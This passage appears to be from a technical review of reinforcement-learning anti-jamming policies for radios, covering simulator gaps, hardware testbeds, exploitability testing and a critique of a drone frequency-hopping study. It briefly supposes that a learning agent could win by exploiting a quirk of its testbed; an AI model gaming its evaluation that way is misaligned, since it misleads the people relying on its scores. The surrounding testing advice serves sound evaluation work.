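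Without fading, and with only one link allowed per channel, the swarm came close to the best possible throughput when there were as many channels as links. With only four channels for ten links, the gap widened. (The ideal strategy in that case leaves six links silent, so average throughput is a poor measure if every member of the swarm needs to communicate.)

A more realistic test added fading and let distant links share a channel. The learned policy beat two simple rules, and with ten links on four channels its margin exceeded 50%. One rule was a bandit method, upper confidence bound (UCB), which chooses the channel with the highest

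$$\mu_j+c\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{n_j}}$$

where $\mu_j$ is the average reward on channel $j$, $n_j$ is the number of times the radio has used it, $t$ is the current time and $c$ sets the bonus for rarely used channels. The other rule stays on a channel until interference rises or the reward drops. Neither rule coordinates the links or anticipates the jammer, so the 50% combines the benefits of coordination and planning.

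Abolhassani and colleagues also paused training and let the transmitters act on local information alone, and the gains persisted. This shows the swarm can work without central control, but they tested it only against the jammer used in training. They leave jammers that learn to future work. An easy first step would be to freeze the policies and change the jammer's thresholds or the order in which it visits the channels.

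### Playing safe or exploiting a weak jammer

Many jammers are simple, which is a reason to train the defender to exploit them rather than to play the equilibrium strategy. A sweeping jammer, for example, moves through the channels in a predictable order, so a defender that hops at random gets jammed when it could have avoided it. The equilibrium's guarantee also fails if the real jammer can follow a hop within the slot.

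The defender, however, rarely knows that its opponent is weak. A jammer could choose channels evenly while the defender is learning, then jam only channel A when an important message is due. Exploiting a particular jammer also requires data on it, which may not exist before the first encounter. Rudolph and colleagues add that in complex games, policies with low exploitability tend to win reliably in practice, even if they aren't perfect equilibria.

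The two-channel game shows how the choice depends on the odds. Let $V$ be the game value, $E$ what the exploiting policy earns against the weak jammer, and $L$ what it earns against a best-responding one. If the safe policy earns $V$ against both, exploitation has the higher expected reward when the probability of facing the weak jammer exceeds

$$\frac{V-L}{E-L}$$

For the policy that always uses A, this is $0.75/1.5$, or one half. With 16 equal channels, however, random hopping already succeeds in 93.75% of slots, so a predictable policy that scores 99% against a weak jammer and 0 against a best-responding one is worth the risk only if the designer is about 95% sure of facing the weak one (own calculation). Exploitation makes most sense when safe play performs poorly, for instance when there are few channels or the jammer covers much of the band.

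A designer can also choose a strategy in between. A defender that uses A with probability $p \ge 0.25$ earns $0.5+p$ against the even jammer and at least $1-p$ against any other. If the mission needs at least 0.6 against every jammer, the defender can use A 40% of the time and earn 0.9 against the even jammer. Chen and Zhou's cap on the probability of a hit works on the same principle.

Adding strong jammers to the training mix will not reliably produce this compromise. If a share $w$ of the training games is against the even jammer and the rest are against a best-responding one, the average reward is highest at $p=1/4$ when $w$ is below one half and at $p=1$ when $w$ is above one half. No share makes $p=0.4$ the single best choice (own calculation). A designer who wants a minimum level of performance has to add it to the training problem as a constraint.

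## Moving from the simulator to real radios

A guaranteed minimum, like every other result of training, holds only in the simulator that produced it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* (2026), a survey of learning in mobile networks, expresses the simulator gap as a loss of reward. Let $J_{\text{sim}}$ and $J_{\text{real}}$ be a policy's average reward in the simulator and on real radios, and let $\pi^*$ be the best policy for the real radios. The gap for a trained policy $\pi$ then has two parts:

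$$J_{\text{sim}}(\pi)-J_{\text{real}}(\pi)=\big[J_{\text{sim}}(\pi)-J_{\text{real}}(\pi^*)\big]+\big[J_{\text{real}}(\pi^*)-J_{\text{real}}(\pi)\big]$$

The first bracket is the loss that even the best policy would incur because real conditions are harsher than simulated ones. The second is the loss from training for the wrong conditions, which a better simulator or more cautious training can reduce.

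### What simulators of jamming leave out

Most anti-jamming simulators reduce a slot to one SINR value and a short list of rules. The effects they leave out hurt some policies more than others, so a simulator can get both the scores and the ranking of policies wrong.

For example, a simulated agent usually reads its state straight from the program. *Defeating Proactive Jammers Using Deep Reinforcement Learning for Resource-Constrained IoT Networks* (Ali, Naser and Muhaidat, 2023) uses learning to protect small connected devices, but the observations such an agent relies on can be hard to get from a real Wi-Fi card. Perfect sensing in a simulator favours policies that react to every observation over policies that need none, such as random hopping.

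A simulator that treats hops as instant favours policies that hop often. A real radio needs the settling time that Im and Lee cite, plus time to process each signal. *Ultra-CAN* (2026), a study of drone links, gives the rule that a radio should leave a channel before the jammer can react. But the receiver in that study handles one burst every 148 microseconds, which limits it to about 6,670 hops per second. A jammer that reacts in 100 microseconds would still jam the end of every hop.

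The policy's neural network adds to the delay. Jagannath, Hamedani and colleagues (2022), in *MR-iNet Gym*, argue that the processors in conventional software-defined radios are too slow for this work. They used radios with built-in graphics processors and compressed the trained network to make it run faster. *DeepWiERL* ran the learning algorithm on the radio's own hardware, which supported 16 times the data rate of a software version.

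Simulated receivers also follow every hop. Suppose a real receiver misses 1% of hops and then takes 20 slots to find the transmitter again. A radio that hops in every slot would lose about 17% of its slots, while one that hops every tenth slot would lose about 2% (own calculation).

The jammer's timing also affects how often random hopping succeeds. With 16 channels, the success rate is 93.75% if both sides change channel at the same instant. If the jammer instead changes channel halfway through each of the defender's slots, it gets two guesses per slot. When half a slot of jamming is enough to spoil a packet, the success rate falls to $(15/16)^2$, or 87.9% (own calculation).

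The usual SINR formula includes only the jamming on the defender's own channel. A real receiver's amplifier also takes in nearby channels, and a strong enough signal there overloads the amplifier and distorts everything the radio receives. Hopping to the next channel then doesn't help, but the agent still gets the full reward for it in the simulator.

Protocols can magnify the damage from jamming. In *Colosseum as a Digital Twin*, Villa, Tehrani-Moayyed and colleagues (2023) jammed a Wi-Fi link in an office fitted with ceiling antennas. Noise on less than 1% of the link's 20 MHz channel cut throughput by 37% to 43%, and noise on half of it cut throughput by 94% to 96%. If throughput had fallen in proportion to the share of the channel jammed, the losses would have been about 0.8% and 50% (own calculation). Wi-Fi spreads each packet across the whole channel, so damage to a small part can ruin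 the packet. A simulator that deducts only the jammed share would underestimate the damage when a jammer overlaps part of the channel.

The jammer can also target the parts of a transmission that the protocol depends on, such as acknowledgements or the known symbols that receivers use to estimate the channel. *Jam Sessions* checked its models of such attacks on five real radios, but tested its learning jammer only in simulation.

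### The jammer is part of the simulator

Engineers can measure their own radio and correct the simulator, but they usually know much less about the jammer, whose simulated behaviour affects the score just as much. Chen and Zhou ran eight methods against four types of jammer. Against the random jammer, all three versions of their own system delivered 3.580 megabits per second and were jammed in one slot in twelve, so a simulator with only that jammer would have shown no difference between them.

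A small error can do a lot of damage, as with the threshold jammer in *How to Combat Reactive and Dynamic Jamming Attacks with Reinforcement Learning*. Its detection threshold is 0.4 after a slot it jammed and 0.2 after a slot it left clear.

In a simulation where the jammer senses without noise and receives all of the defender's transmit power (a gain of 1), the best policy transmits at a power of 0.19 after a clear slot and 0.39 after a jammed one, and achieves 1.54 bits per second per hertz. If the real jammer's detection thresholds are 0.1 and 0.2, half the simulated values, it detects both power levels and jams every slot, and the rate falls to about 0.01 (own calculation).

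A policy fitted to the real thresholds could transmit at a power of 0.09 and earn a reward of 0.93. The more sensitive jammer therefore accounts for 0.61 of the total loss of 1.52, and the badly fitted policy for the other 0.91. An agent that kept learning would lower its power, as the study's agent did when the jammer moved, but a frozen policy would keep getting jammed.

Any thresholds more than 5% below the simulated ones have the same effect, and so does a path to the jammer that is only 0.22 decibels (dB) stronger than expected. By contrast, if the defender misread 10% of its jamming reports, it would still earn 1.46, a loss of only 5% (own calculation). Testers should therefore vary each assumption separately, because a small error in one can do more damage than a larger error in another.

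### Steps towards real radios

Each step between a simple simulator and the field replaces some assumptions with the real thing:

| Step | What changes | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Signal-level simulation | The program generates full waveforms instead of one SINR per slot | Detection errors, jamming that overlaps only part of a signal |
| Recorded spectrum | Real traffic replaces invented traffic | Irregular patterns the designer did not expect |
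| Hardware in the loop | A real radio runs the policy, with interference fed in by cable | Processing delay, settling time, overload |
| Channel emulation | Several real radios communicate through computed channels | Lost synchronisation, protocol failures, interference between users |
| Over-the-air trial | Signals travel through a real room or site | Fading, reflections, stray interference |
| Open range | Distances, terrain and movement are realistic | Weak signals next to strong jammers, moving antennas |

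*Learning an Opponent-aware Anti-jamming Strategy via Online Convex Optimization* (2026) uses signal-level simulation. Its program generates the radar's signal, the jamming and the target's echoes, and the learning algorithms receive the resulting SINR. However, the jammers follow three rules that the researchers wrote.

Recordings give a realistic picture of other people's traffic. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Control for Radar Detection and Tracking* (2020) trained a radar to share a 100 MHz band, first using simulated interference and then using spectrum recorded in the 2,450 MHz band. It also played recorded interference back to real hardware.

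But a recording does not react to the agent. Suppose a follower jammer, which attacks the channel its target used last, is recorded while it follows a radio that hops at random over 16 channels. The recorded attacks look random because the radio's hops were, so a new agent that stays on one channel will seem to succeed in 93.75% of slots when tested against the recording. Against the real jammer, it would succeed in the first slot and fail in every later one (own calculation). Recordings of ordinary traffic, such as those used by Elliott and colleagues, have the same problem, since real networks may back off or retransmit when a radar interferes with them.

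With hardware in the loop, the agent's actions affect a real radio. In *Experimental Analysis of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Spectrum Sharing Radar* (2020), a software-defined radio acted as the radar while a waveform generator added interference. The radar sensed five sub-bands, trained on those observations, and then chose what to transmit.

Learning on hardware also takes time. The radar in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Control for Radar Detection and Tracking* trained on 500 batches of 1,000 pulses, choosing its actions at random. At one pulse every 0.41 milliseconds, that takes about three and a half minutes. When the statistics of the simulated interference changed every 15 batches, a DQN performed unevenly for about 50 batches, or 20 seconds (own calculation). An aircraft flying at 250 metres per second would cover 5 kilometres in that time. A DQN variant with memory performed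 better under these changes.

### Colosseum, and how well it matches the air

The largest public channel emulator is Colosseum, which the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory built for DARPA's Spectrum Collaboration Challenge. According to *Radio Frequency Emulation System for the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency*, it connects 128 two-channel radios. Each of their 256 channels can reach every other through the emulator, giving 65,536 emulated paths. *Colosseum* (2021) introduced it as a testbed open to all researchers.

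The radios transmit into cables instead of antennas. A second set of radios inside the emulator digitises each signal, and programmable chips apply the effects of the simulated surroundings. The signal that reaches radio $j$ is

$$y_j=\sum_i x_i * h_{i,j}$$

Here $x_i$ is the signal from radio $i$, and $h_{i,j}$ lists the delays and strengths of the paths from $i$ to $j$. The convolution $*$ adds up the delayed copies. A jammer's signal is another $x_i$ in the sum. The emulator can load new paths every millisecond to imitate movement. Because nothing goes over the air, researchers can also test jamming that radio regulations would restrict outdoors.

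Villa and colleagues built a copy of their office testbed in Colosseum to check how well it matches reality. They modeled the room in 3D, calculated the radio paths by ray tracing and installed the result, which took about 36 hours of computing. They then ran the same mobile-phone and Wi-Fi jamming experiments on both the real testbed and the copy. *Design and Evaluation of Next-Generation Cellular Networks* (2026) uses the same two platforms.

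The match looked excellent, with an average similarity of 0.987 for throughput and 0.982 for SINR. These scores are correlations. For two series of measurements $x$ and $y$, with means $\bar x$ and $\bar y$, the correlation at zero time shift is

$$\rho=\frac{\sum_n (x_n-\bar x)(y_n-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_n (x_n-\bar x)^2\,\sum_n (y_n-\bar y)^2}}$$

Subtracting the means removes any constant difference between the two series. One phone's SINR differed by about 5 dB between the office and the emulator, a factor of three in power, yet its similarity score was 0.994. The team also took the best score over several time shifts, so a fixed delay would not lower the score much. A high correlation shows that the signal rises and falls in the same pattern, which is useful but not enough for a policy that works just below a jammer's threshold. A path error of 0.22 dB, far smaller than the 5 dB difference,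 would ruin the threshold policy.

*Provable Performance Bounds for Digital Twin-driven Deep Reinforcement Learning in Wireless Networks* (2025) makes the same criticism of fidelity measures in general. They capture particular aspects of the match between a simulator and reality, but it is unclear how they relate to the performance of a transferred policy. Testing the policy on the real network would show how well it performs, but would also take the risk that the simulator was meant to avoid.

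Colosseum also cannot reproduce signals more than about 43 dB above the noise. If a jammer is 10 metres from the receiver and an equally powerful transmitter is 10 kilometres away, free-space loss alone puts their signals 60 dB apart (own calculation), so the emulator could not reproduce both. The most difficult cases for a real receiver may therefore need testing on an open-air range.

Villa and colleagues' jammers transmitted noise regardless of what the link did. Their comparison therefore tests how well the emulator reproduces the effects of jamming, but not whether a simulated jammer makes the same decisions as a real one.

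### Learned policies on the air

Recent over-the-air work tends to cover related problems rather than learned jamming or anti-jamming policies. *JamShield* (2025) tested a learned jamming detector with phones and Wi-Fi equipment in an 80-square-metre laboratory, but a detector doesn't choose a response. *An Open-RAN Testbed for Detecting and Mitigating Radio-Access Anomalies* (2025) tested a response without reinforcement learning. When its program detects jamming, it switches a 5G phone to the most robust modulation and coding that the phone has recently used. With this rule, 95% of packets made the round trip within about 56 milliseconds. A learned policy for 5G should have to beat such a rule, because if the simulator omits the network's existing defences, the policy's measured benefit would include gains that those defences already provide.

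*A Game-Theoretic Learning Framework for Multi-Agent Intelligent Wireless Networks* (2018) describes an earlier testbed in which two users sent pictures over five channels while a jammer swept through the channels. The users learned to avoid both the jammer and each other.

Kafle, Jagannath and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Jammer-Resilient Frequency and Power Allocation*, provide much more detailed results. Their DQN agents choose one of two frequencies and one of three power levels. The team trained them in several simulated networks, averaging the agents' neural networks along the way, and then put the result on two pairs of real radios. The jammer changed frequency at random every 10 seconds. The team compared the agents with a greedy rule, which uses the quieter channel at full power, and with random choices. The table gives the percentage of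 packets delivered, first in three network layouts and then against three types of jammer:

| Test | Learned policy | Greedy rule | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 89.88 | 75.71 | 45.33 |
| Network 2 | 91.23 | 72.45 | 48.88 |
| Network 3 | 90.63 | 76.13 | 47.69 |
| Constant jammer | 97.81 | 88.22 | 54.71 |
| Randomly hopping jammer | 97.79 | 72.45 | 48.88 |
| Sweeping (chirp) jammer | 97.89 | 76.13 | 47.69 |

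The greedy and random scores in the last two rows repeat those for networks 2 and 3 to the second decimal place. This is probably a copying error, so those two rows can't support a comparison. The learned policy still has a clear advantage in the other four. Some of this advantage may come from coordination, since two pairs that both choose the quieter channel at full power will interfere with each other.

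None of these jammers reacted to the radios. With two channels and one jammer that moves every 10 seconds, a radio can do very well by switching channels as soon as packets fail and only then. If the jammer picks either channel with equal probability, it lands on a link's channel about once every 20 seconds. If jamming caused all the losses in the first three rows, the link lost roughly 2 seconds each time (own calculation), which would be a long reaction time. A jammer that followed the link could exploit that delay, so the results don't show how the policy would perform against one.

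They are also only a rough measure of the simulator gap. In simulated training, the share of successful transmissions approached 100%, about 10 percentage points above the first three rows. But the real networks also differed from the training networks, and the radio tests counted delivered packets rather than successful transmissions. The team later tested three pairs of radios outdoors against two jammers and published a video of the trial.

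To separate the causes, testers should run the same frozen policy against the same jammer at every step, alongside a fixed rule such as random hopping. If both get worse when the test moves to hardware, the simulator overestimated how well radios perform in general. If only the learned policy gets worse, it probably depended on some detail of the simulator. Testing several separately trained copies of the policy also helps. Jagannath and colleagues found that training runs in an unchanged simulator ended with very different rewards, so a single copy's poor result on hardware may just come from an unlucky training run.

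Real radios can also fail in ways that nobody thought to simulate. In DARPA's first Spectrum Challenge, teams programmed radios to compete for the same channel, and one of the two tournaments allowed them to interfere with each other. Tam Harbert reported for IEEE Spectrum that in one match of the final, a team opened its transmission by drawing its logo in the spectrogram, the display of signal strength by frequency and time. This somehow kept its rival from registering its program and starting to transmit. The result surprised both teams and the organiser, Yiftach Eisenberg, who said "none of us could have ever predicted or tested for" such things.

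Most simulators would miss this failure because their episodes all begin with the link already working. A trial on real radios should therefore include switching on, joining the network and reconnecting while the jammer is active. Testers also need to look at how a policy won, because a learning agent rewarded for beating its rival could have found the same trick and earned a high score that depended on a quirk of the testbed.

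### Varying the simulator, and fitting it to measurements

When designers don't know a simulator's parameters exactly, they can train the policy on many versions of the simulator. This is called domain randomisation. Each episode draws a set of parameters $\xi$, such as path losses, delays and detection thresholds, from a chosen distribution $p$, and training looks for the policy with the best average result:

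$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p}\big[J_\xi(\pi)\big]$$

In the threshold example, suppose the designer knows only that the real thresholds are between 50% and 100% of the simulated ones. If every value in that range is equally likely, sending at 0.13 after a clear slot and 0.19 after a jammed one comes within 1% of the best average. These are the rates in bits per second per hertz (own calculation):

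| Real thresholds | Trained on exactly 0.2 and 0.4 | Trained on the range | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 and 0.40 | 1.54 | 1.20 | 1.54 |
| 0.18 and 0.36 | 0.01 | 1.20 | 1.43 |
| 0.10 and 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.77 | 0.93 |
| 0.08 and 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.77 |

Varied training lowers the rate by 22% if the original simulator was right, but the resulting policy averages 1.07 over the range, against 0.16 for the policy trained on exact values. As the last row shows, the main weakness of varied training is that it offers no protection outside the range.

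Another option is to train against the worst parameters in the range instead of the average ones. In this example, the resulting policy would send at 0.09 and earn 0.93 anywhere in the range. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025), a review, describes a related method in which a second agent learns to disturb the first during training. It also covers meta-learning, which trains a policy to adapt to the parameters it encounters. The threshold policy can't adapt this way because it stores only whether the jammer hit the last slot.

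The strongest evidence for domain randomisation comes from robotics. The drones in *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained with thrust, drag and inertia varied by 10% either way, mass by 5%, and control delays of up to 40 milliseconds. The policies flew real drones without further training. Narrow ranges were enough because the researchers already had an accurate model of their drones. A designer might know the radio's own delays that precisely, but is unlikely to know an enemy jammer's threshold to within 10%.

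Kafle and colleagues found that training across five simulated networks improved both the reward and the share of successful transmissions in an unfamiliar ten-node network, which was also simulated. Their over-the-air trials didn't include an agent trained on a single network for comparison, so they don't show how much the varied training helped on real radios.

Wider ranges also cause problems. *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Radio Access Networks* (2025) warns that careless randomisation can create physically impossible cases, such as channels with no path loss. It can also make rewards vary so much that training becomes unstable or the agent forgets what it learned earlier. A jammer that detects any signal, however weak, would be equally unhelpful for training the threshold policy, because no power level avoids detection and the agent could only learn to give up.

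Measurements can narrow the ranges. *Sim2Field* (2025) suggests using received-power readings from phones to correct the path losses and building materials in a ray-traced model, but doesn't test this. It predicts that some gap will remain however detailed the model is, and also recommends random variation. Villa and colleagues say that adjusting the gains of the emulated radios could compensate for the 5 dB difference. Jagannath and colleagues feed what they learn from the hardware back into the simulator, so that its simplifications reflect how the real radios behave.

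Fitting the simulator to the jammer is harder. Against the threshold jammer, a defender with 101 power levels could find the lower threshold with seven test transmissions, halving the range each time and staying silent for one slot after each hit (own calculation). But this works only if the jammer responds to the tests as it normally would. A jammer that recognised the tests could ignore weak signals until the tests ended, and the defender would then fit its simulator to a threshold that was too high. Designers can rely on measurements of their own radio and the site, but they should keep a wide range of jammer behaviour in the simulator even after observing the jammer.

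## Attacking the trained policy to find its worst case

However many jammers the simulator contains, a real opponent can study the finished policy and look for the one behaviour that defeats it. Testers can do the same before deployment. They want to know the policy's exploitability, which is how far it falls below the game value against the opponent best suited to beat it. If $u(\pi,\sigma)$ is the average result of defender policy $\pi$ against jammer strategy $\sigma$, and $v$ is the game value, then

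$$\text{expl}(\pi)=v-\min_{\sigma}u(\pi,\sigma)$$

Exploitability is never negative, because no defender can guarantee more than $v$. With 16 equal channels, uniform random hopping has an exploitability of 0, while a fixed sequence of channels has an exploitability of 0.9375, because a jammer that knows the sequence hits every slot. In the two-channel game with a value of 0.75, exploitability is 0.75 for always using channel A and 0.25 for picking either channel with equal probability.

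### Freezing the policy and training a jammer against it

The standard test treats the finished policy as a fixed target:

1. Freeze the policy exactly as it will be deployed, including any randomness in its choices.
2. Train a jammer against the frozen copy, and reward it for destroying whatever the mission needs.
3. Repeat with other learning algorithms, other starting points and other assumptions about what the jammer can observe.
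4. Run each finished jammer against the policy again, on fresh runs, and report the worst result.

Because the frozen defender no longer learns, an ordinary algorithm such as a DQN or PPO can search for the best response.

The testers also have to decide how much the jammer may know. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022), the attacker can run the victim's neural network on any input but can't read its weights. Similar access is a reasonable assumption for a radio, since an enemy may capture one.

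A trained jammer $\hat\sigma$ is only one of all possible strategies, so its result gives a lower bound:

$$v-u(\pi,\hat\sigma)\le\text{expl}(\pi)$$

If the jammer cuts the success rate on 16 channels to 60%, the policy's exploitability is at least 0.3375, and a better jammer might do more damage. A jammer that learns nothing and keeps attacking channels at random hits 6.25% of slots whatever the defender does, so the bound is 0 for every policy, including one that sweeps through the channels in order. An attack can therefore fail because the attacker is weak, so this test can prove that a policy is unsafe but can't prove that it is safe.

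Playing trained policies against each other does not replace this test. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) studies agents for a card game and reports that agents closely matched in direct play were 28 points apart against an opponent trained to beat them. That gap is uncertain because the paper used only one attack run per defence. The paper also states that it did not measure the exploitability of its final agent, which is probably higher.

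Training a good attacker can take a lot of compute. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a method that takes less, MADRID, which searches directly for situations in which a policy plays badly instead of training an opponent. For a radio, these could be particular combinations of starting channel, traffic and jammer position. The search finds such situations quickly, but a tester still has to check whether a jammer could cause them.

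For a very simple policy, testers can calculate the exploitability exactly. Suppose the defender's next channel depends only on its current one, and the jammer knows the current channel and covers one channel per slot. Let $P_{ik}$ be the probability of moving from channel $i$ to channel $k$, and $\mu_i$ the long-run share of slots on channel $i$. The jammer can't influence the hops, so its best response is always to attack the most likely next channel. With $N$ channels, this gives

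$$\text{expl}(\pi)=\sum_i\mu_i\max_k P_{ik}-\frac1N$$

Unlike an attack, this calculation can show that a policy is safe, though only in the game as modelled.

### A drone that learned to dodge one jammer

In *Deep Q-Network Based Resilient Drone Communication* (January 2026), Grekhov, Kharchenko and Kondratiuk report an impressive score without attacking the trained policy to find its worst case. Their simulated drone sends one packet per hop on 16 channels, against a jammer that predicts each hop from the drone's past moves. The drone uses a small DQN whose only input is the current channel. The DQN trains after every hop for 1,500 hops, while the share of random hops falls from 90% to 5%. The reward is −2 for a hit and about +1 for a clear slot, plus 0.02 times the entropy of the drone's channel use, a measure of how evenly it uses the channels.

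The abstract concludes that the agent learns "a uniform random frequency-hopping policy", which would leave the jammer nothing to predict. The paper's own training record contradicts this. The first two columns below come from the paper, and the others are own calculation:

| Hops so far | Success rate (%) | Hits so far | New hits | New hits expected with uniform hopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 87.50 | 25 | 25 | 12.5 |
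| 400 | 91.00 | 36 | 11 | 12.5 |
| 600 | 93.00 | 42 | 6 | 12.5 |
| 800 | 94.75 | 42 | 0 | 12.5 |
| 1,000 | 95.80 | 42 | 0 | 12.5 |
| 1,200 | 96.42 | 43 | 1 | 12.5 |
| 1,400 | 96.86 | 44 | 1 | 12.5 |

The paper says it calculated these success rates over the last 100 hops, but 94.75% of 100 hops isn't a whole number. All seven rates match whole numbers of hits if they are running totals instead. The bit error rates, which do seem to cover the last 100 hops, are consistent with this. They are about 0.0003 at hop 1,200, which is what one jammed slot in 100 would produce, and about 0.00002 at hops 800, 1,000 and 1,400 (own calculation).

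The jammer therefore hit 42 of the first 600 hops and only 2 of the next 800. Uniform random hopping would be expected to take about 50 hits in those 800, and its chance of taking two or fewer is less than one in a billion billion (own calculation), so the drone can't have been hopping uniformly. The 5% of hops it still made at random would be expected to take about 2.5 hits, so the jammer hit practically none of the hops the network chose.

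The advantage over uniform hopping came late, although the paper attributes it to "residual exploitation at the beginning of training". In the first 600 hops, the drone did slightly worse than uniform hopping, with 42 hits against an expected 37.5.

The drone learned to dodge this particular jammer. By the end, the jammer hit one hop in 400, whereas blind guessing would have hit one in 16. Performance against an opponent that does so much worse than guessing is weak evidence of how the policy would fare against a competent one. With the 99.75% success rate from the last 800 hops, the formula above gives a lower bound of −0.06, which is uninformative.

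The paper describes the jammer in three incompatible ways. In one, it moves to the drone's previous channel with probability 0.8. In another, it draws a channel at random, giving more weight to moves the drone has made more often. In the description of the program, it attacks the most frequent past move. The weighted draw fits the results badly because it gives even unused moves some weight. With the usual setting, a jammer using it would have hit the drone at least ten times on average in the last 800 hops (own calculation).

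An opponent that always attacks the most frequent past move is easy to dodge. Suppose the drone has moved from channel 3 to channel 7 ten times, and the jammer starts hitting it there. The network lowers its estimate for channel 7, and the drone starts moving to channel 12 instead. The jammer keeps attacking channel 7 until the drone has made the new move about ten times. Each switch can therefore protect the drone for longer than the last, which would explain why hits became so rare.

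This protection depends on the network continuing to change. A frozen copy that always takes the action with the highest estimate always moves from a given channel to the same next channel. Within 16 hops it must return to a channel it has already used, and it then repeats the same cycle. A jammer starting with empty counts would then hit every hop. If the frozen copy still made 5% of its hops at random, its success rate would eventually settle at about 4.7%, and the exact formula gives an exploitability of 0.89 (own calculation). So the network that scored 99.75% in late training could fail almost completely against the same jammer once training stopped.

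The paper also compares two jamming powers, with a success rate of 96.29% when the jammer was 1.2 times as strong as the signal and 97.27% when it was half as strong. Grekhov and colleagues take the small difference as evidence that predictability matters more than power, but power can't affect the success rate in the program as described. A success is any hop on which the jammer picks a different channel, and a hit earns −2 at either power, so the difference must be chance (own calculation).

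The study also tested error-correcting codes, which add redundant bits so the receiver can correct some errors. Over the last 100 hops, a code that corrects one error cut the loss of 1,000-bit packets from 1.28% to 0.083%. For 100,000-bit packets, the loss fell only from 19.1% to 13.9%, although the discussion section gives a loss below $10^{-11}$ at that size. These codes help with occasional errors from fading but can't repair a jammed packet. Even at the lower jamming power, a 1,000-bit packet would contain about 28 errors (own calculation), but the strongest code in the study corrects only ten.

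Grekhov and colleagues acknowledge they tested only a jammer that looks one hop back. They also say the system needs no shared keys or synchronisation, but random hopping needs a shared secret. If the network alone determines the hops, anyone with a copy of it can also predict them.

### Why an entropy bonus did not make the hops unpredictable

The study's bonus uses Shannon entropy:

$$H=-\sum_{i=1}^{16}p_i\ln p_i$$

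Here $p_i$ is the share of past hops that used channel $i$. The maximum is $\ln 16=2.773$, which the drone reaches by using all channels equally often. The bonus ignores the order of the hops, so a drone that repeatedly sweeps channels 1 to 16 in order also reaches the maximum, even though anyone who has watched one sweep can predict every later hop.

The bonus is also too weak to matter much. It is worth at most 0.055 per hop, while a hit lowers the reward by about 3. The bonus barely depends on what the drone does next, because one hop hardly changes the shares. After 1,000 hops, choosing one channel over another that the drone has used twice as often raises the immediate bonus by only about 0.00001 (own calculation). The network's input doesn't include the shares either, so given that input the bonus is practically a constant, which can't change the best policy.

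A better kind of bonus rewards the entropy of the policy's choice in each state. A sweeping policy earns nothing from this bonus because the policy always makes the same move in a given state. If the bonus has weight $\alpha$, the best policy picks each action with probability proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}$, where $Q$ includes future bonuses.

The entropy weight then strongly affects how predictable the policy is. Suppose one channel appears to be worth 0.1 more than the other 15, which are equal. The policy picks that channel 91% of the time with a weight of 0.02, 15% with a weight of 0.1, and 7% with a weight of 1 (own calculation). The drone study's weight of 0.02 would therefore allow very predictable hopping even with the right kind of entropy.

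Designers can also remove the policy's randomness after training. If the deployed radio always takes the most likely action, as software often does by default, it becomes predictable however large the entropy bonus was. A random policy also isn't necessarily robust. *DiffFP* (2025) notes that maximising entropy works well in standard control tasks but struggles when opponents adapt and keep changing what the agent has to learn.

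### Measuring how well a jammer can predict the next hop

A direct measure of unpredictability is the accuracy of the best predictor of the next hop. Let $h_t$ be everything the jammer has observed up to slot $t$, $c_{t+1}$ the defender's next channel, and $f$ a rule that guesses it:

$$A=\max_f\Pr\big[f(h_t)=c_{t+1}\big]$$

If a jammer attacks the channel it predicts and hits a share $A$ of hops, the defender's success rate is $1-A$. For example, if the jammer predicts 30% of hops correctly, the success rate is 70%. For uniform random hopping over 16 channels, $A$ is 1/16, or 6.25%, so the success rate is 93.75%. If the defender doesn't react to jamming, its exploitability is $A-1/16$.

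A policy can have a serious weakness even when its entropy is high and the entropy measure takes order into account. For example, a policy that puts 30% of its probability on one channel and spreads the rest evenly over the other 15 has an entropy of 2.51 nats in every slot, which is 90% of the maximum. A jammer that stays on the favoured channel still hits 30% of hops, almost five times as many as under uniform hopping (own calculation).

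To estimate $A$, testers can record a long run of the frozen policy, train several predictors on the first part and measure their accuracy on the rest. The simplest predictor always picks the most-used channel, the next uses the last hop, and others use more of the history. Testing on unseen hops matters because a predictor with a long memory can easily memorise the record without finding a real pattern.

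The longer memories are necessary. In a 256-hop cycle called a de Bruijn sequence, every possible move from one channel to another, including staying put, occurs exactly once. A drone that repeated this cycle would use all channels and make all moves equally often. It would earn the maximum entropy bonus, and a predictor that knew only the last channel would do no better than chance. But each pair of consecutive channels has only one possible successor, so a predictor that remembered two channels would be right every time.

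More memory also requires more data. A table of counts needs 256 entries to predict from one past channel, 4,096 for two and 65,536 for three. The 1,500 hops in the drone study would provide less than one example per two entries in the two-channel table. A neural network that reads the history can learn from less data if the pattern is regular.

Predicting the defender's next channel from a recording misses weaknesses that only an active jammer can trigger. Suppose a defender hops uniformly at random over 16 channels, except that it always goes to channel 1 after a hit. In a recording without jamming, no predictor does better than 6.25%. An active jammer, however, gets its first hit after 16 slots on average, and can then keep the defender on channel 1 indefinitely by attacking that channel (own calculation). Testers should therefore use prediction as a quick first check, and then train a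 jammer that interacts with the policy.

### Attacks through what the agent observes

An attacker can also corrupt the policy's observations so that it chooses bad actions. The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes attacks that make small, carefully chosen changes to an agent's observations, and notes that changes designed against one neural network can also mislead another. Unlike false rewards, these attacks work on a policy that has stopped learning.

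Researchers study these attacks with a state-adversarial Markov decision process. The world is in state $s$, but the agent sees a false state $\tilde s$ that the attacker picks from a set $B(s)$ of possible distortions. The worst-case value of a fixed policy is

$$\tilde V^\pi(s)=\min_{\tilde s\in B(s)}\sum_a\pi(a\mid\tilde s)\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\big[r(s,a)+\gamma\tilde V^\pi(s')\big]$$

The false state changes only the agent's action, while the reward and the next state still depend on the true state. The test result depends heavily on which distortions $B(s)$ includes. The test rejects good policies if $B(s)$ contains distortions that no transmitter could produce, and it misses real attacks if $B(s)$ is too small.

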